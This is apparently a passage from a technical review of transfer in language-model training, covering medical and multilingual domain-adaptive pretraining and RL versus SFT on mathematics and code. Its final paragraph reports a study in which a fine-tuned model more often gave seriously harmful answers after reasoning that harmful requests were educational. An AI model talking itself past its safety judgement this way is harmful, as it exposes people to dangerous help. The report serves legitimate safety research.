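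BioMistral changed in the opposite direction. It beat its base model on six datasets with separate prompts and on none when both used BioMistral's prompt. BioMistral's answers were the same in both cases, so the base model must have done better with BioMistral's prompt than with the one selected for it. For some MMLU subjects, the selection relied on as few as 11 validation questions, too few to find the best of 110 prompts reliably. Part of the advantage of BioMistral, the most successful medical model, may therefore also come from its prompt, although with no worked examples it won on four datasets whether the prompts were separate or shared.

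The many ties are also weak evidence that DAPT has no effect. Suppose that, on a test of 200 questions, the medical model correctly answers 20 that the base model misses, and the base model correctly answers 12 that the medical model misses. The medical model is four percentage points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +9.5, so the result counts as a tie. Nine of the 13 datasets have between 100 and 310 test questions, and on these the method would miss most gains of a few points. It would miss small losses just as often, however, and the medical models still had three times as many clear losses as clear wins.

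Not all seven models are examples of DAPT, which means training on unlabelled domain text. Clinical-Camel's training data included chatbot conversations and exam questions, and OpenBioLLM's developers haven't disclosed theirs. BioMistral, BioMedGPT-LM and the two Meditron models were trained mainly on biomedical papers, with clinical guidelines added for Meditron. Together, these four had 6 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses.

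### How domain text can weaken answers

Two models, Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, account for 22 of the 34 losses. Jeong and colleagues scored the text each model wrote, so a model that repeated the list of options or gave an ambiguous answer got no credit. When they instead made every model choose one of the answer letters, these two models together lost on only three datasets, and the total for all seven models became 10 wins, 66 ties and 13 losses. Many of the original losses must therefore have come from failing to answer in the required form, which makes them weak evidence about medical knowledge.

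Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, had already found a similar split. They continued pretraining LLaMA-7B on biomedical abstracts, financial news or court opinions, and tested each version on tasks from its own domain. When the models were then fine-tuned on the tasks, the continued pretraining raised average scores in all three domains, from 64.2 to 66.5 in biomedicine, from 79.9 to 80.9 in finance and from 42.0 to 45.4 in law. With prompting alone, it lowered the average from 44.2 to 41.7 in biomedicine and from 58.6 to 57.6 in finance, and raised it slightly in law.

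Their explanation is that domain text adds knowledge but weakens the model's ability to answer prompts. Text from one domain contains few kinds of question and answer, so training on it alone gives a model little practice in responding to varied requests. Fine-tuning restores this ability for the target task, so the added knowledge can improve the model's answers.

The direct evidence for added knowledge is weak. On tests of the models' knowledge, scores rose by only 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.6 in law. Cheng and colleagues call the damage to prompting drastic, which is too strong for changes of −2.5, −1.0 and +0.8 points. However, the larger LLaMA-13B lost 3.9 points in biomedicine, so increasing model size didn't eliminate the problem.

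Their remedy is to turn each domain text into a reading exercise. Simple patterns find material for questions in the text itself. If "therefore" joins two sentences, for instance, the exercise asks whether the first implies the second, with "yes" as the answer. A title becomes the answer to a request for a summary, and a sentence full of technical terms becomes the answer to a request to use those terms. Each text gets about two such questions, and Cheng and colleagues mix the results with general instructions and answers from outside the domain. These are the average prompting scores for LLaMA-7B:

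| Further training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw domain text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| General instructions | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw domain text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Reading exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Reading exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

Combining the exercises with general instructions gave the best score in every domain, but not all of the gain came from the domain text. General instructions alone, with no financial or legal text, produced three-quarters of the gain in finance and over four-fifths in law. The exercises added another 1.2 points in finance and 0.7 in law. The domain text clearly mattered only in biomedicine, where the exercises added 4.0 points. Cheng and colleagues didn't test exercises made from text in an unrelated domain, which would have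 shown how much of that benefit came from practice at answering questions.

In the terms of the 2020 studies, the remedy adds task similarity to domain similarity, because the extra training now resembles the tasks the model will have to do. *TransformLLM* (2024) extends the idea to legal models by having a language model write the exercises. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) formats the training objectives as dialogue to preserve the instruction-following of models already trained as assistants.

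Keeping some general text in the training data also helps. In Liu and colleagues' midtraining experiments, on models of only 70 million and 160 million parameters, mixing general text with code or mathematics gave better results than the specialised data alone, even on the specialised targets. *ADEPT* (2025) limits the loss of general ability by training only 15% of the parameters, mostly in copies of the layers that matter least for that ability. It reports gains of up to 5.58% over ordinary continued pretraining on mathematical and medical benchmarks.

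### What remains after fine-tuning

If lost prompting ability hides a real benefit, fine-tuning should reveal it in the medical models too. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the first study, tested this by fine-tuning both models in each pair with small sets of added parameters. The training settings were chosen separately for each model.

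On questions of medical knowledge, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons, tied the other 12 and lost none. Even BioMedGPT-LM, which had lost with prompting on 12 of 13 datasets, won on three of four datasets. DAPT thus still worked in the setting closest to that of Gururangan and colleagues. But the average gain was 1.6 points, which is small given the compute needed to pretrain a large model on a large corpus.

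The study also added eight datasets based on hospital notes, with tasks such as working out what an abbreviation means or whether a patient has diabetes. After fine-tuning, the medical models won only 6.7% of these comparisons and tied 90.7%. With three worked examples and no fine-tuning, they won 26.7% and lost 56.7%, though only three of the datasets had notes short enough for this test.

Hospital notes and research papers are both medical text, but notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and grammatical errors, and most of the medical models had trained on papers. Their failure to transfer is therefore consistent with domain similarity predicting transfer, if the domain is defined narrowly. Still, a developer can't assume that medical papers are suitable training data for medical work, much as RCT's abstracts were poor training data for ChemProt.

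Jeong and colleagues suggest that DAPT adds little because the general models were already trained on the same papers. Public pretraining collections often include PubMed, the main source of text for the medical models. Jeong and colleagues also observe that OpenBioLLM, built on Llama 3, won less often after fine-tuning than models built on the older Llama 2. That would be consistent with DAPT helping newer models less, but each model was tested on at most four knowledge datasets here. OpenBioLLM-70B won on two, and the most successful Llama 2 models won on three.

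### German and Portuguese: text further from the pretraining data

Medical writing in languages other than English is a natural test of whether DAPT helps more with text the general model has seen less of. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to pick 7.3 million medical documents from a German web collection and continued pretraining three instruction-tuned models on them. They then merged each adapted model with its original by interpolating between their parameters, to recover the ability to follow instructions.

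The table gives average accuracy on four sets of German medical questions. The last row is a control in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same amount of unfiltered German text, less than 1% of it medical.

| Model | Original | After further pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
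| Qwen2.5-7B, unfiltered German | 59.1 | 61.7 | 62.9 |

All three models improved, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained over six points, much more than the gains in English. These results, which compare each model with its own base, are among the best recent ones for DAPT. But the researchers didn't tune prompts separately, so the comparison is less strict than that of Jeong and colleagues.

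After merging, the unfiltered German text used as a control raised Qwen2.5's score by 3.9 points, and medical text added another 2.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from more training on German, or from further training of any kind. The standard error of each average is about 1.6 points, so the additional gain from medical text is uncertain. On the MedQA exam questions, unfiltered text did as well as medical text. Doll and colleagues still conclude that the medical filtering has a significant impact, which is more than this single comparison supports.

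The strongest model, which has 24 billion parameters, gained least. In a second test, where another language model judged pairs of written answers, its merged version lost to the original, while the merged Qwen2.5 beat its original by 66% to 33%. Merging also had side effects. The adapted Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before.

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues followed eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters through the same kind of training. The judged quality of the models' answers reached 90% of its eventual improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Ratings for clarity and engagement levelled off early, while those for factual accuracy kept rising until the end. The difference between 1.7 and 3.5 billion tokens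 just misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that a model can sound like a medical text before its medical knowledge improves much. On HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models finished with higher scores than their original versions.

A Portuguese study had more favourable results for larger models. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025), Doll and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on legal, medical, accounting or general text. They report that the specialised models beat the general ones at every size for the same compute, and that the advantage grew with size, contrary to their expectations. Because the general models also received further training, this is good evidence that the choice of domain matters, and not only in medicine. But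 they measured perplexity on exam questions, which can improve without the model choosing more correct answers.

None of these experiments varies only the distance from the pretraining data, so the language results support the idea indirectly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes a Japanese model built from Llama 2 that kept improving with more training data, which also fits the idea. At the other extreme, *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs* (2024) found that further pretraining can make a model worse at predicting text from the domain it trained on, as had happened to RoBERTa with news.

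### Specialised and general models in 2026

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, finds that some recent medical models do beat the models they came from on most of its datasets. Baichuan-M2, for example, has an average win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for Qwen2.5-32B. But Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before answering and Qwen2.5-32B doesn't, so medical data may not be the cause of the higher win rate.

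On one question set in *HealMed* (2026), which tests models in several languages, the medical reasoning model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B scored 61.3, while Qwen2.5-72B, the general model it was built from, scored 47.3. Much of that gap may come from reasoning rather than medical specialisation, since Qwen3-32B, a general model, went from 37.8 to 58.1 when its reasoning mode was switched on. Claude Sonnet 5, a general model with no medical version, scored above 70.

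Gains on exams also don't always carry over to clinical work. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a benchmark meant to reflect real clinical records. MedGemma-4B and m1-7B-23K, two medical models with strong gains on exam questions, did worse on it than their base models. Among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the general Qwen3-8B had the highest average score. The largest general models scored well above all the small specialised ones.

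For English medical questions, then, a developer with access to a leading general model has little reason to expect DAPT on public papers to improve on it. DAPT is more promising for a hospital that must run a small model on its own computers, particularly in a language or on a kind of document that was rare in the model's training data. Outside researchers can't measure how much DAPT would add to the leading closed models, because they can't continue pretraining them.

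## Reasoning training across mathematics, code and other domains

Developers now commonly finish a model's training with mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check, and hope that the improvement carries over to other subjects. This is transfer between tasks, as in Vu and colleagues' experiments with BERT, but these models write out their reasoning before answering. The training method is also a variable, since developers can train on the same problems in two quite different ways.

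In reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, the most common algorithm, then compares the attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the words in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to reproduce written solutions, usually from a stronger model.

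### Six domains, separately and together

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six domains. They drew 3,000 problems from each domain for a transfer experiment and used RL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set. They trained another copy on all 18,000.

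| Domain | What the model has to do | Where the answer goes | Tests of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve competition problems | In a box | MATH500, AMC, AIME24 |
| Code | Write programs | In a program, which is then run | HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench |
| Science | Answer university-level questions | In a box | SuperGPQA |
| Logic | Solve grid, ordering and pattern puzzles | Between answer tags | ARC-AGI, Zebra Puzzle, Ordering Puzzle |
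| Simulation | Predict a Python program's output or infer its input | In a block of structured data | Code I/O |
| Tabular | Answer questions about tables | In a box | HiTab, MultiHiertt |

Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the model trained on a different domain. Logic, simulation and tabular scores rose substantially only when the model trained on their own domain. The 32-billion-parameter version showed much the same pattern, except that tabular scores also rose a little with training on other domains.

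The model trained on the mixture did about as well in each domain as the model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. The mixture included the same 3,000 problems from the target domain, so this result shows that adding the other 15,000 did little harm, but not that they could replace the domain's own problems.

These "domains" are groups of tasks, so they differ in what the model has to do as well as in their text. Code and simulation both consist of Python programs, yet training on code did little to improve performance on simulation. Shared text was not enough for transfer here, just as it wasn't for BERT on the Penn Treebank. But the simulation result comes from a single test of 200 examples. On CRUXEval, where the model must also work out a program's input, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 69.4, while Cheng and colleagues'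 model, trained on all six domains, scored 61.7.

Difficulty also affected transfer. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on the easier tests, but much less on the harder AIME24 and LiveCodeBench. It hardly raised scores on ARC-AGI and Code I/O, which had started among the lowest. Logic and simulation may therefore seem to need their own training data partly because their tests are hard.

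The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Training on only the harder mathematics problems, rather than a full range, raised the AIME24 score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3 to 73.1. The source domain and the target were the same in both cases, so domain similarity can't explain the nine-point drop in HumanEval.

### Reasoning or answering in the right form

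Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Domains Interact*, using a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, except in the first row, which gives the range across the four runs at the first training step.

| Training domain | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
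| At the first step | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Training on each domain raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points, but the logic and puzzle scores rose a lot only after training on the same kind of problem.

The low starting scores suggest that much of the transfer was not an improvement in reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25, but the model began at about 10 and was still below 25 after training on mathematics. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. The same may be true of MATH500. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got 70.8 from the same model without further training, higher than every MATH500 score in the table. Almost any training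 that rewards a complete answer in the right place could produce gains like these, much as web tables improved GPT-2.

Cheng and colleagues tried to rule this out by training until scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment with the larger model, which follows instructions better. But a similar problem may affect their logic results. On Zebra Puzzle, where the model fills in a grid from clues, their models scored 39.4 and 45.2, while none of five models that others had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored above 1.2. The test gives partial credit, so even a grid filled in at random should earn several points, which suggests that the other models probably failed to give their answers in the required form. Answer format can't explain the tabular results, though, because tabular problems use the same boxed answers as mathematics.

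Mathematics scores can improve even when the training prompts have no checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Open-ended writing improved more when the training prompts were more open-ended, and only when a model did the scoring.

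The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics and then science, the model scored 83.3 on mathematics and 40.8 on science. In the reverse order it scored 77.8 and 25.4. The two runs used the same data, so no measure of similarity between the domains could predict the difference.

### Pretraining exposure as an explanation

Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science transfer easily because they are so common in pretraining data. RL on problems from almost any domain can then bring out abilities the model already has. Logic puzzles and program simulation were presumably rare in pretraining, so the model has to learn them by training on problems of the same kind.

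Gururangan and colleagues expected DAPT to help less in domains close to the pretraining text, the opposite of the pattern proposed for RL. The two ideas are compatible if DAPT mainly adds knowledge and RL mainly improves how the model uses knowledge it already has.

However, Cheng and colleagues inferred how much of each domain was in Qwen's training data rather than measuring it, and the less familiar domains also had hard tests and unusual answer formats. Their two closely related domains show how unclear "exposure" can be, since a model trained on millions of Python programs may have had very few exercises in predicting a program's output.

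Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled exposure directly by pretraining small models (100 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem is a network of quantities that a program turns into a story, so the same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The models saw problems of up to 20 steps in one story setting but only the simplest problems in a second, and the frequency of these simple problems was varied. Zhang and colleagues then used RL on problems of every length, half from each setting.

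When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to produce correct solutions there. At 1%, the models could solve even 20-step problems in that setting at least once in 128 attempts, so a little exposure to the basics was enough for RL to build on.

This is good evidence that exposure matters, but it doesn't fully support Cheng and colleagues' account. Half of the RL problems came from the second setting, so models with too little exposure failed even when trained on the target domain's own problems. Qwen, by contrast, learnt logic puzzles very well when trained on them. If Zhang and colleagues' result applies to larger models, Qwen must already have seen enough of the basics of logic puzzles for RL to work. A test of Cheng and colleagues' explanation would vary pretraining exposure to one domain and then use RL only on another.

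### The same problems, two training methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether models that improve at mathematics also improve elsewhere. They averaged the relative gain over a group of tests, using the same formula as Vu and colleagues' relative transfer gain, and divided it by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$TI_{\text{group}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

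A transferability index (TI) of 50 means that the relative gain was half as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means that scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

They first surveyed released models. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, all nine SFT models in their published results had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from models that had only been pretrained. An instruction-trained model can lose more on such tests, so the survey can't show whether the difference came from the training method or the starting point.

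The controlled comparison by Huan and colleagues removes this problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems with SFT and, separately, with RL. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with correct answers. For RL, the model attempted the problems itself, and they used the correct answers only to check its attempts.

| Test | Before | SFT | RL |
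|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
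| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two models did about equally well on these mathematics tests, but on the other tests RL raised every score and SFT lowered six of eight. Both models trained on the same problems, so a similarity measure that uses only the problems, such as TextEmb, would give them the same similarity score for each target and can't explain the difference.

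The two methods were closer on the middle group of tests, from GPQA to HeadQA, than the published index suggests. The index is 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT, but recalculating it from the scores gives about 84 and 86. Both figures come mostly from ACPBench, where scores rose from 10.7 to over 65, a relative gain of more than 500%. On the other three tests, RL gained 26% on average and SFT gained nothing. Most of this difference came from programming.

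Some of the SFT model's scores also fell too far to be explained by a loss of ability. HaluEval questions require yes-or-no judgements, so a score of 2.3 is far below guessing and must mostly reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't use. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on solutions from the same teacher, its HaluEval score rose from 54.7 to 72.0 after one pass through the data. A model that has learnt to reason at length before answering may do badly on a test that requires an immediate "yes" or "no".

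The comparison also controls for less than it seems to. The SFT model was trained on another model's writing and the RL model on its own, so RL was less likely to change how the model writes. On IFEval prompts, the divergence between the word probabilities of the trained and original models was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for a second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning. The amount of training text also differed. The RL model learnt from about 1.1 million attempts, 16 per problem, while the SFT model had one solution per problem and went through the set one and a half times.

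### Longer training and more solutions

Ren and colleagues found that the SFT result depends heavily on when training stops. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long mathematics solutions and tested it along the way. These are averages over three runs:

| Passes through the data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| ¼ | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
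| 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 2 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

After a quarter of a pass through the training data, the average answer to a GPQA question had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000, with a limit of 32,768. The model had apparently learnt to write long answers before it learnt to reach a conclusion. With more training, the answers became shorter and the scores recovered, eventually exceeding the original model's on all four tests. Someone who stopped after one pass would have concluded that SFT on mathematics transfers poorly.

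The benefit depended on the model, too. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained in the same way, finished slightly worse than it started on both MATH500 and LiveCodeBench.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, using the same base model and problems, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. However, their RL model reached only 19.7 on AIME24, while Huan and colleagues' reached 55.7 from the same base model. Huan and colleagues probably stopped SFT too soon, and Ren and colleagues had a weak RL run. Ren and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general advantage for SFT.

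Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amount of data more carefully. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on these other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. The gap nearly closed when SFT used as many correct solutions as the model had produced during RL, about 39,000. When they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions to match the total number of attempts, SFT did as well as RL or better.

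The source of the solutions mattered as much as their number. The best SFT model was trained on a mix of solutions, 90% from the model already trained with RL and 10% from Qwen3-14B. This is strong evidence that SFT can transfer as well as RL, but it does not show that SFT can replace RL, because most of the solutions came from the RL-trained model.

Answer format probably affects this comparison too. Three of the 12 task sets account for about eight of RL's ten points. One of them is MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. The original model scored 9.2 on it, the RL model scored 45.7, and a model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1, far below guessing.

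*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also finds that ordinary SFT generalises well if the prompts are varied and the solutions include reasoning. These results suggest that RL transfers more reliably than a short run of SFT on another model's solutions, and that much of its advantage comes from the quantity and source of the text it learns from.

### Content against procedure

Ren and colleagues also varied what the solutions contained. One set kept the mathematics problems and final explanations but removed the long reasoning before them. Another kept long reasoning but replaced the problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A third used programming problems with long reasoning. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes:

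| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| Programming, long reasoning | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

Training on Countdown, a number game, helped far more on AIME24, a set of competition problems, than training on mathematics problems without the reasoning. Countdown teaches almost no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic, but its solutions involve trying an approach, checking it and going back, which also helps with harder problems. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker at mathematics, gained almost nothing in mathematics from the same game, so this procedure seems to help only models that already have enough knowledge to use it.

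The last two rows show that training on a test's own domain gave the best score, by 5.7 points in mathematics and 11.8 in programming. Training on the other domain still produced 89% of the in-domain gain in mathematics and 60% in programming. The programming solutions came from a separate collection, so some of the difference may be due to how the solutions were written.

Long reasoning also transferred to unwanted behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base gave seriously harmful answers to 20.0% of the requests in a safety test. After training only on mathematics problems, it did so for 53.7% of requests when the training data included long reasoning and 23.3% when the reasoning was removed. In the cases Ren and colleagues examined, the model often began with a warning, reasoned that the request was educational, and then answered it.
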